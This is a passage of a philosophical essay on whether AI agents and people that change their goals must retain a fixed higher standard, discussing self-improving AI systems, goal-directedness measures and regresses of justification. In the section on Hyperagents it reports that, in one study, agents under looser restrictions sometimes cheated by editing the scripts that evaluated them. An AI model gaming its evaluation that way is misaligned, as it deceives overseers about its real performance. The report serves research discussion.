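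When Du and colleagues used SAGA's inner loop alone to design antibiotics, it found molecules that had high predicted activity against bacteria but were poor drug candidates. The full system, running without human help, identified a trade-off between activity and drug-likeness, and found that the top molecules contained many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. It then wrote a new score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and the next molecules were better balanced. The researchers had 28 of SAGA's molecules made. Four cut *E. coli* growth by more than 80% when combined with a compound that helps drugs get into the cell, and one of these showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective concentration.

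The user's high-level goal stays the same throughout a run, as do any background and requirements the user adds. For antibiotics, the goal was in effect to find molecules that are potent, new, safe and practical to make. The scientists also chose the tests for judging the final candidates. SAGA did produce a new measure, since nobody had supplied metabolic stability as a score, but it did so by working out what the user's words required. Richardson would recognise this as making a vague end more definite. The fixed standard is written in plain language that a language model has to interpret, and it does not itself give each molecule a number.

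Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, considered giving their system a single objective for choosing objectives. They decided against it because this "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level". Instead, their system wrote 42 objectives for judging programs that solve a type of logic puzzle, and let the objectives vote on which programs were best. Each objective's weight in the vote was proportional to

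(typical agreement with the other objectives) × 0.9^(rounds since the system wrote it),

and was zero if the agreement was negative. For example, an objective with an agreement of 0.6 that the system wrote five rounds ago would count for 0.6 × 0.59, or about 0.35.

None of the 42 objectives had overall control, but the voting rule never changed, and it favoured new objectives that agreed with the rest. The human research goal and the types of test puzzle were also fixed. The researchers acknowledge that the rule cannot distinguish an informed majority from an echo chamber, so they let another language-model agent adjust the weights. They compared whole runs using their own measure, the largest puzzle size at which a program solved more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. The full voting system reached size 1,280. A single expert-supplied objective reached 2,560 in one run and 640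 in another, so writing new objectives was not clearly better than keeping a good one.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built programs that can rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. They did this because a program that improves another program is limited by its own design. A third program added to improve the second would have the same problem, as would every program added after it. In the main experiments, the programs could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing which programs to build on. The researchers say that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, its execution environment and its objective.

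This comment doesn't separate hardware limits from standards of evaluation. Hardware limits what a program can do, but it doesn't rank anything as better or worse, so a fixed boundary need not include a fixed standard. The behaviour of these systems doesn't prove that a fixed standard is unavoidable either, because their designers fixed the evaluation for practical reasons, including safety and fair comparison between runs. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra report that when they tried looser restrictions, the agents sometimes cheated by editing the scripts that evaluated them.

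### Rewriting two levels as one

Gershman grants that his two-level model can be rewritten as a single level with a larger state, which opens the way to a more general argument for a fixed objective. The larger state includes the agent's room, its current goal and all its estimates, and choosing a goal becomes one more action. The reward is then the prediction error, which the agent calculates by a fixed rule. On this description the agent has had the same goal throughout, to get pleasant surprises, and the different rooms were ways of getting them.

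Gershman mentions that modellers can treat hunger similarly, either describing an animal's wants as changing when it gets hungry or counting hunger as part of its circumstances, so that it always has the same preference for food when hungry. He favours two levels partly because they make planning easier. In a house with 100 rooms, any of which can be the goal, the single-level agent has to plan over 10,000 combinations of room and goal, even before counting its estimates. The two-level agent picks a goal and then plans over 100 rooms. He also thinks two levels describe people better, since people tend to persist with a goal they have picked even when it turns out to be poor.

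In Gershman's agent, the rewriting only reveals an objective that he had put there. The general claim is that every system that changes its goals has an unchanging objective one level up, even if nobody wrote one into it. A defender of this claim would have to construct an objective for those systems, which is always possible. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) show in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that any process maximises a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. They add that this function is not "optimizable" in any useful sense, because its definition depends on the outcome it is supposed to guide.

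The banker who became a nurse, for instance, maximises a function that gives 1 to banking until forty followed by nursing, and 0 to any other life. If she had become a sculptor, we could have written a function for that instead, and we can write one for a stone rolling down a hill. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same point about expected utility, which can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function can score whole histories of actions. The general claim is therefore true if any function counts, but, as with Richardson's deliberator, it does not show that the banker used such a function to choose.

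The triviality objection does not apply to every higher objective. Gershman could write U down before his agent acted and use it to predict where the agent would go. So we need a way to distinguish an objective like U from one that somebody made up after the agent acted.

### What would make a higher objective real

For the purposes of the numbered argument, a higher objective is real if the system uses it to select its goals. Two further signs of such an objective are that it predicts what the system will do in new conditions and that it is simpler than a list of what the system has done.

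*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and measures goal-directedness by how much it helps. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who thinks the mouse moves at random will give each direction a probability of one half, and the average logarithm of the probability she gives to the mouse's actual move is −0.69. Someone who thinks the mouse wants cheese, but is not perfectly reliable, can raise this average to −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is how goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

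The triviality objection returns if we can choose what the goal is about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of making exactly the movements it makes. A mouse that always turned left, regardless of where the cheese was, would get the highest score for the goal of turning left. They address this by defining goals in terms of results, such as getting cheese, and excluding the system's actions. They also mention penalising complicated goals, which would count against the function for the banker's life, since it is as long as her biography.

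A goal can predict an agent's behaviour in familiar conditions without being its true goal. The agent that learned to seek red things looked like a door-seeker until somebody painted a door blue. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while spurious ones stop, though they left this for later work. U does well on this test. Suppose we correct the agent's estimate for the unpractised room from 0.2 to 0.81 without letting it go there. If the agent chooses by U, it will lose interest in that room, which we would not expect from a list of the rooms it has visited so far.

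Even so, behaviour may not settle whether the agent uses U or only acts as if it did. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural definitions are too permissive unless carefully qualified, and gives the example of stones that crave cheese. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a system a score of zero for anything it cannot affect, which may rule out the stones, but the 2025 paper argues that similar cases remain. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of a language model finding its way across a grid. They compared its routes with the best possible ones and decoded its representations of the grid and of its plans. They concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot characterise how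 an agent represents and pursues its objectives.

With a program like Gershman's, we can also change the part itself. If we replaced U with V, the agent would go back to the practised room, so U affects what it selects. We can't do this to the banker, but the other two signs still apply to her. Perhaps she has always wanted to be useful to people she can see. That description is much shorter than her biography, and it predicts that she would leave nursing too if the hospital moved her to an office. If no such description did better than a record of her choices, we would have no reason to believe in an unchanging standard behind them.

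### Laws of change and standards of choice

Some regularities in how goals change satisfy part of this test without being standards at all. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, models a self-modifying system as the repeated application of a function, which takes the system as it is now and returns the system as it will be next. For a simple illustration, suppose an agent divides its effort between research and comfort, and let w be the share that goes to research. Every year the share changes by the rule

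new w = 0.5 × w + 0.2.

If w starts at 1, it becomes 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and keeps approaching 0.4. The rule is simple and predicts the agent's goals as far ahead as we like. An observer might say the agent is trying to get w as close to 0.4 as it can, because the distance halves every year.

But the rule doesn't compare one value of w with another. An agent that judged its goals by their closeness to 0.4 would move straight to 0.4 if it could, whereas this agent will take the same slow path whatever opportunities it has. The rule is a law of change, which describes what the next goals will be given the present ones. A standard is something a system uses to select among possible goals, and an agent can fall short of it by choosing badly. If w went from 1 to 0.9 in the first year, contrary to the rule, that would show that we were wrong about the law, not that the agent had made a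 mistake.

The same system can follow fixed laws and also have a standard for comparing goals. Gershman's agent obeys the laws of its program, and one part of that program compares goals by U. Knowing that the program follows fixed rules is not enough to find this standard, so we have to look at what the program does when it selects a goal. For the same reason, someone who argues that a brain must have an unchanging standard because the laws of physics don't change has shown only that there is an unchanging law.

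The claim that a fixed standard always remains also rests partly on a logical error. Perhaps every choice of a goal requires some standard, but it does not follow that the same standard is behind every choice, just as everybody having a mother does not mean that everybody has the same mother. Goertzel describes three designs in which this difference matters. Each system has a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals should change, for example that they should change only gradually. The first design fixes both the metagoal and the metric used to measure how much has changed. The second lets the metagoal change gradually, and the third lets the metric change gradually too. The third system would have a metagoal at each moment but might not keep any of them permanently. Goertzel only sketches the mathematics and has not built such a system. Still, the paperclip machine that ended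 up working against paperclips had already gone through a series of standards like this.

So it is not true that an unchanging standard must remain one level up. This is less of a victory over the numbered argument than it may seem. At each change the system still relies on a standard it already has, and its first standard was supplied. If there is no standard at some change and only a law, the new goal is like the one the planner acquired through an electrical fault, which premise 2 does not count as authored. (Whether a series of standards could begin or end in some better way is the problem of the regress.)

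An experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent is choosing its own goals or still following a fixed standard. Thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island. Eko had no task or score, only a prompt to continue whenever it stopped. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Cloos and colleagues point out that in earlier work on self-directed agents, an engineered signal such as novelty or prediction error still defined progress. Here nothing outside the agent scored its activities, but the language model, the prompts and a short file describing Eko as curious and easily bored stayed fixed.

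The model and Eko's notes largely determine what Eko does next, so they supply a law of change. It is less clear whether they also contain a fixed standard. In each of 25 successive sessions, one of the agents drew a figure on the ground with blocks. It started each session by reading the list of what it had already made and picking something that wasn't on it. It therefore used variety as a standard, which probably came from the file and the model's training. But variety alone would not have led it to draw a sailboat, which it chose as a companion to an anchor it had drawn earlier, so its past work had given it another basis for choosing.

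Another agent recorded a juggling marathon of 50 catches. It later checked the timings and realised that the cube had never been in the air, because the agent had been picking it up again immediately. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to juggle or keep records, although it had presumably learned from human writing that a catch only counts if the object has left your hand.

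## The regress of standards and the ways to stop it

The agent that restarted its juggling marathon had adopted a stricter rule, that a catch counts only if the cube has left the hand. Someone could ask what makes this rule better than the old one, what method the agent used to choose it, or where the agent got it. Each question can be asked again about its own answer, so each starts a regress. People who say that every standard needs a further standard often treat these regresses as one, although some cause much more trouble than others.

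### Justification, procedure and causal origin

The question of origin is the least troubling. The agent's rule probably came from human writing, which came from people who had seen jugglers, and so on back through causes that nobody would call standards. Natural selection gave animals hunger without a measure written down anywhere. The series of standards can therefore end while the series of causes continues. An endless series of causes may still be objectionable for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares the claim that every event has an earlier cause with the rule that every natural number has a successor. Both generate an infinite series in the same way. Nobody objects to infinitely many numbers, but infinitely many past events, each before the next, would conflict with the evidence that time began with the Big Bang.

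The regress of procedure can prevent an agent from ever adopting a rule. If the agent must first choose a method for adopting rules, and before that a method for choosing methods, and so on, every choice has to wait for another and none can come first. The agent avoids this problem if it examines its methods only when something goes wrong, as when the timings showed that the cube had never been in the air. It can always examine another level, but it doesn't have to work through infinitely many levels before it starts.

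When one standard is justified by another, it matters whether each borrows its authority from the next. In the encyclopedia's illustration, Anne gets a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last lender, who is now a bag short, but if it never ends, Anne has a bag and nobody has lost one. A means borrows its worth in the same way. If exercise is worth doing only for health, health is worth having only for work, and work only for something further without end, it is hard to see where the worth comes from. Aristotle makes the same point when he says that desire would then be empty.

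Some philosophers think an endless series is less mysterious than it looks. Ricki Bliss and Graham Priest point out that every member has an explanation, namely the next member, and that only the series as a whole lacks one. Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which is on if and only if its neighbour is on. They could all be on or all be off, and nothing in the row determines which. This gap is serious for standards, because one endless series might support kindness and another making paperclips, and we could not tell from the approval within each series which of them had any authority.

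Peter Klein, who defends infinite series of reasons for beliefs, denies that the reasons borrow from one another. A further reason must always be available, but what makes one belief a reason for another may simply be that it makes the other probable. This is harder to copy for values. Exercise is a means to health whether or not health is worth having, and for just that reason, being a means does not make exercise worthwhile. Someone who wants an endless series of values needs a link that confers worth without passing it along, and it is not obvious what that link would be. (Whether a series of ever higher standards could settle on a fixed verdict is a separate, mathematical question.)

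### The problem of the criterion

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces a related, much older puzzle to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic. To sort true claims from false ones we seem to need a criterion, but to check the criterion we seem to need some claims that we already know to be true. Michael DePaul gave a moral version, asking which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. The banker has the same difficulty in deciding whether nursing is a better life than banking. She could use a test of what makes a life good. But she would reject any test that gave the highest score to a life spent tormenting patients, so she also uses her verdicts about lives to judge the tests.

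Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, recognised three responses. A particularist starts from some cases and works out the criterion from them, while a methodist starts from a criterion and uses it to decide the cases. A sceptic holds that neither can come first and concludes that we cannot begin. Chisholm thought all three beg the question, since even the sceptic assumes that neither can be settled without the other. He preferred particularism, because a methodist's criterion would be sweeping and arbitrary and would probably rule out much that we know, but insisted that the problem "has no solution".

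The route planner is a pure methodist. It ranks routes by a single criterion, minutes, and has no separate judgements about particular routes that could count against that criterion. The banker has both a criterion and judgements about particular cases, so when they conflict she can revise either. Philosophers call this method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together reflective equilibrium. It is one circular response to the regress, and the alternatives are to stop at some standard or to let the regress continue forever.

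### Stopping at an end, a commitment or a fact

Anyone who stops the regress at an ultimate value has to recommend it without appealing to what it brings. As Moen observes, we justify prosperity by what it brings, such as food and medicine, but a value we could justify that way would not be ultimate.

One answer is that some ends are self-evident. A person in agony does not need an argument that agony is bad, and any argument we gave her would have premises less obvious than its conclusion. This answer is plausible for agony but less so for a complete set of ends, because different people have found pleasure, virtue, knowledge and the development of one's talents obviously worth having for their own sake. People can also know that several things are good without knowing how to trade them off. The Raiffas, for example, could have been certain that comfort and research both mattered without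 knowing how to weight them.

Another way to stop the regress is with a bare commitment. Moen examines a version by the novelist Ayn Rand, who held that life is the ultimate value, but that ethics guides only those who choose to live. On this view, the choice comes before reason and morality. Douglas Rasmussen objects that people could then opt out of their obligations by choosing otherwise. Darryl Wright gives the example of suicide terrorists, who can hardly have chosen to live but surely still have obligations.

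Irfan Khawaja replies that a starting point can be conditional without being arbitrary. Nobody can prove that a statement and its denial are never both true, yet anyone who argues against this principle relies on it. Perhaps anyone who acts relies on the value of life in the same way. Moen answers that an agent has to value staying alive to some extent, since the dead cannot act, but doesn't have to hold life as the ultimate value. A hedonist, for example, can want to live for the sake of the pleasures ahead.

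A bare commitment stops the regress of procedure, because the agent uses no method to make it. The regress of justification remains, since the agent could have committed to making paperclips in the same way. A defender of bare commitments would also have to explain how such a commitment differs from the electrical fault that gave the planner a new objective.

Realists about value stop the regress at facts about what is worth pursuing, which they think hold whatever anyone chooses. On this view, a standard is right if it fits those facts, as a map is right if it fits the coastline, and no further standard is needed. Realists can also accept that the banker's parents may have taught her to notice suffering, because a value can be taught and still be correct, just as arithmetic is true even though children learn it from teachers. If realists are right, premise 3 is false of her, because she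 has reasons that do not come from anything she already pursued.

Realists face a difficulty over procedure. If someone must first show that her sense of what matters is reliable, she faces the problem of the criterion again. If she need not, her knowledge may be too easy to acquire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes this worry. She could consult her moral sense about a hundred cases, check each answer using that same sense, find that they always agree, and conclude that it never errs. A realist can reply that eyesight has the same problem and people still rely on it. But people who misjudge a glass door find out when they walk into it, and it is less clear what would reveal a moral mistake.

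### Rebuilding the boat at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank while they stand on the others, but they can't take the ship into dry dock and start again from the keel. Applied to values, the image suggests that the banker can question her ambition while relying on her honesty and affection, and can question her honesty later. She can examine any of her values, but not from a position outside all of them. Ernest Sosa, weighing the same choice in the theory of knowledge, contrasted the solid pyramid of those who want foundations with the "risky adventure" of the raft.

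Mutual support can mean two things. In a plain circle, one value is good because of a second and the second is good because of the first, which looks like two people vouching for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with holism, on which justification applies to the system as a whole, and each part is justified only by belonging to it. In Schmidtz's circle, survival serves the things we live for, and they strengthen our will to survive. This circle is easier to defend if we read it holistically. A life in which wanting to live and having something to live for sustain each other may be good as a whole, but that judgment relies on a view about which wholes are good.

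Neurath's image also makes revising values look easier than it is. A sailor can tell that a plank is bad because it lets in water, whatever anyone aboard thinks of it, and the crew keeps the aim of staying afloat through every repair. When someone revises her values, only two things could expose a bad value as a leak exposes a bad plank. One is value that exists independently of her, but accepting this turns the coherentist into a realist. The other is incoherence, though a set of cruel values might be as coherent as a set of kind ones. The image does show how an agent could revise any of its standards using only the standards it has, but it doesn't help the agent choose between two coherent sets of values.

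### What the tortoise would not accept

The regress of procedure assumes that using a standard takes a further standard. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why this cannot always be so. Achilles wants the tortoise to accept a small piece of geometry:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
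- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that too, and writes it down as C. The tortoise agrees, then asks why he must accept Z if he accepts A, B and C. Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the tortoise asks the same question again. Some months later, the tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

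On the usual reading, Achilles goes wrong by writing down a rule of inference as one more premise. Inferring is something one does with premises, and adding another premise is not a way of doing it. The same is true of applying a standard. If the planner could not apply "show the quickest route" without first consulting "show the route that the objective ranks highest", it would need another standard to apply that one, and so on without end, so it would never show a route. In fact it computes the times and shows the quickest route. Every agent that acts must apply some standard without consulting another about how to apply it.

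The lesson seems to apply to desires too. A man may want to catch a train and know that he has to leave now, yet stay in his chair. Giving him a further desire to take the means to his ends would not help, because he would have to take the means to satisfying that desire, which is what he fails to do. Peter Railton and James Dreier both connected means-end reasoning with Carroll's story. Brunero (2005) rejects their accounts of the connection and offers another, on which being instrumentally rational involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. *Constructivism and particularism* holds that the lesson "carries straight across" from reasoning about beliefs to reasoning about action, because it concerns the norms of reasoning in general.

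The comparison with logic holds for how a standard is applied, but not for whether the standard is right. A route planner that always showed the slowest route would also apply its standard without consulting a further one. Logicians can test a rule of inference by asking whether it ever leads from truths to a falsehood. A standard of value would have a comparable test only if there were something that could make it right or wrong, which realists assert and their opponents deny.

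Constructivists hold that a standard is right because sound practical reasoning supports it, not because it matches an independent fact. Drawing on Carroll, they can argue that some norms are not optional for an agent, since a being that never took any means to its ends would not be acting at all. Demanding a further standard to justify such norms is like the tortoise's demand for another line in the notebook. (In Christine Korsgaard's version, the regress ends with a law that the will gives itself.) The constructivist account explains why the stopping place is not arbitrary, without positing any strange facts. But Moen's point about the hedonist also applies here. A maker of paperclips can take the means to its ends and avoid contradiction just as a nurse can, so constructivists have to show that reasoning requires a good deal more.

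### Examining a mind with that same mind

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different account of where justification ends. He begins with an urn from which three red balls and six white ones have been drawn. If the maker of the urn picked the proportion of red balls at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. Whether red looks likely after the same nine draws therefore depends on the starting assumption, and the draws do not settle which assumption to start with. There could even be minds that expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. They would treat their method's past failures as a reason to keep using it.

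Yudkowsky leaves every assumption open to question, including the reliability of his own brain, but he has to use that brain to question it. Even a decision to trust a computer instead would be his own. An argument that started from nothing would have to persuade a listener who did not already draw inferences, which would be like trying to persuade a rock. This is close to Carroll's lesson. Yudkowsky thinks examining an assumption with a mind that relies on it is importantly different from declaring it off limits, because someone who examines it may find that it fails.

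The obvious objection is that this is circular. He concedes that his justifications eventually loop, but denies that every loop is as good as his. A sheet of paper could read "everything on this sheet is true" and then give the wrong mass for a helium atom. Believing the sheet would not be a way to learn about the universe, because it involves no observation. His own loop includes an explanation of how his mind came to match the world, since natural selection would have eliminated brains that drew backwards conclusions from experience.

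A critic can answer that Yudkowsky uses ordinary reasoning to tell good loops from bad ones, and that the backwards minds would use their own reasoning to approve of their own loop. Yudkowsky could not convince them and does not claim that he could. His advice is sensible for anyone who has only one mind to think with. But any mind could follow it, so following it can't show which minds are right.

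This matters more for values than for beliefs. A creature that draws the opposite lesson from experience will get hurt and probably die young. A machine that ranks everything by paperclips will judge its goal of making paperclips by the same measure, and will find that the goal has worked very well. The appeal to evolution also supports values less than beliefs, because selection kept whichever human desires led to descendants, whether or not the things desired were worth having. The method works best where an agent's standards conflict. Yudkowsky notes that people who leave a religion do so because of doubts that arose while they still believed, for example when their prayers went unanswered. The banker may have begun to doubt the value of money after seeing what her working hours did to her family, but only because her family already mattered to her.

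### Choosing an ideal self

Some philosophers hope to derive a firm standard of value from the agent herself. On the view the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism, something is valuable for me if, and because, a suitably improved version of me would value it. This allows people to be wrong about what matters even if no values exist independently of them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring, so its happiness was never valuable for him.

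Carlsmith was drawn to the view, but he argues that it can't supply the authority people want from it. A machine with "maximise paperclips" written in its code needs no idealising, since anyone can read its goal. Human values are tangled, and the idealising procedure is supposed to determine what they amount to, so we can't test the procedure by whether it preserves them. Suppose Carlsmith's fully informed self has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in intricate patterns, for reasons it cannot explain to him. Carlsmith would rather create happy puppies. Either the other self sees something precious that he has missed or it has gone badly astray, and he has no standard for telling which.

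He considers three ways of picking the right procedure. It might follow from the facts alone, for instance if the ideal self is the one with full information. But people who read the same books in a different order may end up with different values, and if we cannot learn what to want for its own sake from ordinary knowledge, we may not learn it from complete knowledge either. The right procedure might be the one I favour now. But my present views about procedures may conflict, and relying on them would exempt them from the scrutiny that all my other attitudes get. Finally, it might be the procedure that my idealised self would favour. That is circular, and almost any procedure could pass, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

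To illustrate the problem, suppose the banker's idealisation consists of nine well-informed copies of her, who debate for years and then vote on what she should do with her life.

| Copies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nursing | Teaching | Banking |
| 3 | Banking | Teaching | Nursing |
| 2 | Teaching | Banking | Nursing |

If the career with the most first choices wins, the copies choose nursing, which has four. If they drop the career with the fewest first choices and vote again, teaching goes out and banking beats nursing by five to four. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, teaching wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. The copies could vote on which rule to use. But if each copy ranks the rules by the careers they lead to, the nine rankings are the same as before, so whichever rule the copies use to count that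 vote will win it.

Carlsmith finds the same problem at every level. If ten copies of a person could settle the matter by thinking for a thousand years, he asks, why not use a hundred copies, or add another team to check each step of the first team's reasoning? Any stopping point seems to leave room for a mistake that a longer process would have caught. He concludes that people can't rely only on discovering who they are, and must partly create themselves by deciding which of their possible selves to listen to. One of his friends was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, whatever procedure had produced it.

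One reply is that some vagueness is acceptable. Hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith wants to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if his possible selves disagree about much else. In the election, if all nine copies ranked a life of fraud last, it would lose under all three rules. Carlsmith accepts this, and it gives the subjectivist at least a partial standard.

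Another reply is to proceed by small steps, where a person chooses a self who is only a little better rested and better informed, and that self chooses the next. This deals well with tiredness and ignorance, but the later selves will eventually face the same choices between procedures. Someone who already has firm convictions can also lose by deferring to reflection, because following a procedure with no special authority might lead her to abandon them. This undermines the argument that we should defer because we gain if all procedures agree and lose nothing if they don't.

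Self-creation has the same problem as Richardson's sovereign deliberator, whose decision either rests on a standard she already has or looks arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer. He suggests that such choices at least differ from picking between two identical bales of hay, because the chooser is not indifferent. That seems true, but if she isn't indifferent, it is presumably because of something she already cares about.

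A subjectivist can be content with this. She can say that someone who asks her to justify all her values at once wants a judgment from no point of view, and that no such judgment exists. She can question each value from the standpoint of the others, and once she has answered every doubt she actually has, she needs no further justification. Her first values came from somewhere, as everyone's did, and they can be hers even if she didn't choose them. (Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a desire one's own by appealing to desires about desires.) However, a reflective paperclip machine could defend its values in the same way, and by its own standards it would be making no mistake. The subjectivist can grant this and still have good reason, by her own values, to switch it off.

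## Chains of higher-order standards that converge

Someone who questions each of her values from the standpoint of the others can also ask how much weight each value should have, then how much weight each should have in answering that question, and so on without end. No level is final, but an endless series can still lead to a definite result. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … has no last term, but adding more terms brings it as close to 1 as anyone likes. The verdicts of higher and higher standards can approach a single answer in the same way, if each standard gives some weight to its rivals.

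### Two standards that give each other some weight

Suppose the banker has two standards for judging careers. Standard A ranks them by how much good they do for other people, and standard B by how comfortable a life they allow. Each standard also assigns weights to both standards. A gives weight 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B.

So A's weight should be 0.8 by one standard and 0.4 by the other. The banker could average the two figures, but she needs weights for the average, and the two standards give different ones. With A's weights she gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and with B's weights 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. These still differ, so she averages again.

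| Level | A's weight, using standard A | A's weight, using standard B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.6752 | 0.6496 | 0.0256 |

Each gap is 0.4 times the one before, and both figures approach 2/3. This is a fixed point, a value that the procedure returns unchanged. If A has weight 2/3 and B has weight 1/3, the weighted average of the original figures is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

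The banker may be able to stop much sooner. Suppose nursing scores 9 by A and 2 by B, and banking scores 3 by A and 8 by B. Nursing wins whenever A has more than half the weight. The two standards favour different careers at the first level, but both favour nursing from the second level on.

In general, if A gives itself weight a and B gives A weight b, each level multiplies the gap by a − b. The gap disappears in the long run unless each standard gives all the weight to itself (a − b = 1) or all the weight to the other (a − b = −1). In the first case the gap stays the same however many levels the banker adds, and in the second the two figures swap places at every level.

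If only one standard is dogmatic, it ends up with all the weight in the limit. For example, if A gives itself all the weight while B still gives A 0.4, then A's weight using B rises from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.784, and approaches 1. The paperclip machine's standard is dogmatic in this way, so its weight would also approach 1 when paired with any standard that isn't.

### Moral theories and rules for acting in doubt

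Philosophers have studied a regress of this kind in people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose the banker, now a nurse, wonders whether to tell a dying patient a comforting lie. She gives a probability of 40% to a theory that forbids the lie, and 30% to each of two theories that require it for different reasons. Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, describes several rules that she might follow:

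- My Favorite Theory tells her to act on the most probable theory, so she should tell the truth.
- My Favorite Option tells her to do what is most likely to be permissible, so she should lie.
- A third rule tells her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying how strongly each theory favours an option by the theory's probability. If the first theory counts 10 against the lie and the others count 2 for it, she should tell the truth, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 2.

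She now needs a way to choose among the rules, and she may have doubts about that as well.

Philip Trammell proved that these doubts resolve under certain conditions. At each level the nurse must take only finitely many rules seriously, and each rule must give every option a value on a common numerical scale. The rules must also be "compromising", meaning that when the rules one level down disagree about an option's value, each rule assigns it a value strictly between their lowest and highest. The range of possible values then narrows at every level.

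The range can narrow at every level without closing to a single value. If it loses a quarter of its width, then a ninth of what is left, then a sixteenth, and so on, it keeps shrinking but always stays more than half as wide as it was at the start. Trammell's result therefore comes in two versions. The first assumes that the nurse has the same doubts at every level, as the banker did when she reused her four weights, and that the rules respond smoothly to small changes in the values they take in. Under these conditions, the range closes to a single value. The second version drops both conditions but allows more levels after the first infinite series. If some disagreement remains after infinitely many levels, the nurse can ask how to act given that disagreement, which starts a new series. Mathematicians number such levels with the transfinite ordinals, which continue after all the whole numbers.

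One of Trammell's examples concerns a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Someone is evenly split between valuing it at its average and using a cautious rule that values it halfway between its average and its worst case. The two rules give 0.5 and 0.25 at the first level and 0.375 and 0.3125 at the second, and both approach one third. A sure option worth exactly one third is therefore just as good as the gamble. But at every finite level, the averaging rule ranks the gamble above the sure option and the cautious rule ranks it below. A short proof reveals the tie, which nobody could discover by working through a few levels.

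Rules that do not compromise cause problems even when the agent almost entirely rejects them. Trammell considers a gamble with a 99% chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing. The agent is 99% confident in averaging at every level and gives the remaining 1% to a rule that values each option by its worst case. Averaging gives the gamble a value of 0.99 at the first level, 0.9801 at the second, and 1% less at each level after that. From level 917 on, the gamble is worth less than a sure option worth 0.0001, an implausible result. If the agent also gives a little credence to a best-case rule, the range of values never shrinks.

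Tarsney doubts that Trammell's result solves the regress in general. The result applies only when standards compromise between theories and give numerical verdicts. These restrictions are serious, because My Favorite Theory adopts one theory's verdict whole and many moral theories do not give numerical verdicts. The result refutes the claim that doubt at every level must leave an agent with no answer, but it does not show that an ordinary nurse's doubts would converge.

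### A rule that applies to those who doubt it

Tarsney's own solution is to stop at the second level. He first assumes that a rule applies to someone only if she accepts it, or has at least used a higher rule to take her doubts about it into account. He adds that a reasonable person has some doubt about every rule at every level. It follows that she may never do anything, even if she can carry out any calculation instantly and without effort. Tarsney finds this unacceptable, so he gives up the first assumption. He argues that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they think of it, a position he calls externalism.

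Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, hold that the true moral theory has this status. If that theory permits the lie, the nurse may lie, even if all her evidence suggests that lying is wrong. Tarsney's more modest externalism gives the status only to the enkratic principle, which requires people's choices to fit their beliefs about what they have reason to do. For people in doubt, he interprets this as maximising expected choiceworthiness, although he thinks a somewhat different version may be better. Bostrom's machine used the same kind of average when estimating what was in the envelope. The nurse may doubt the principle, but she doesn't have to settle that doubt before acting on it.

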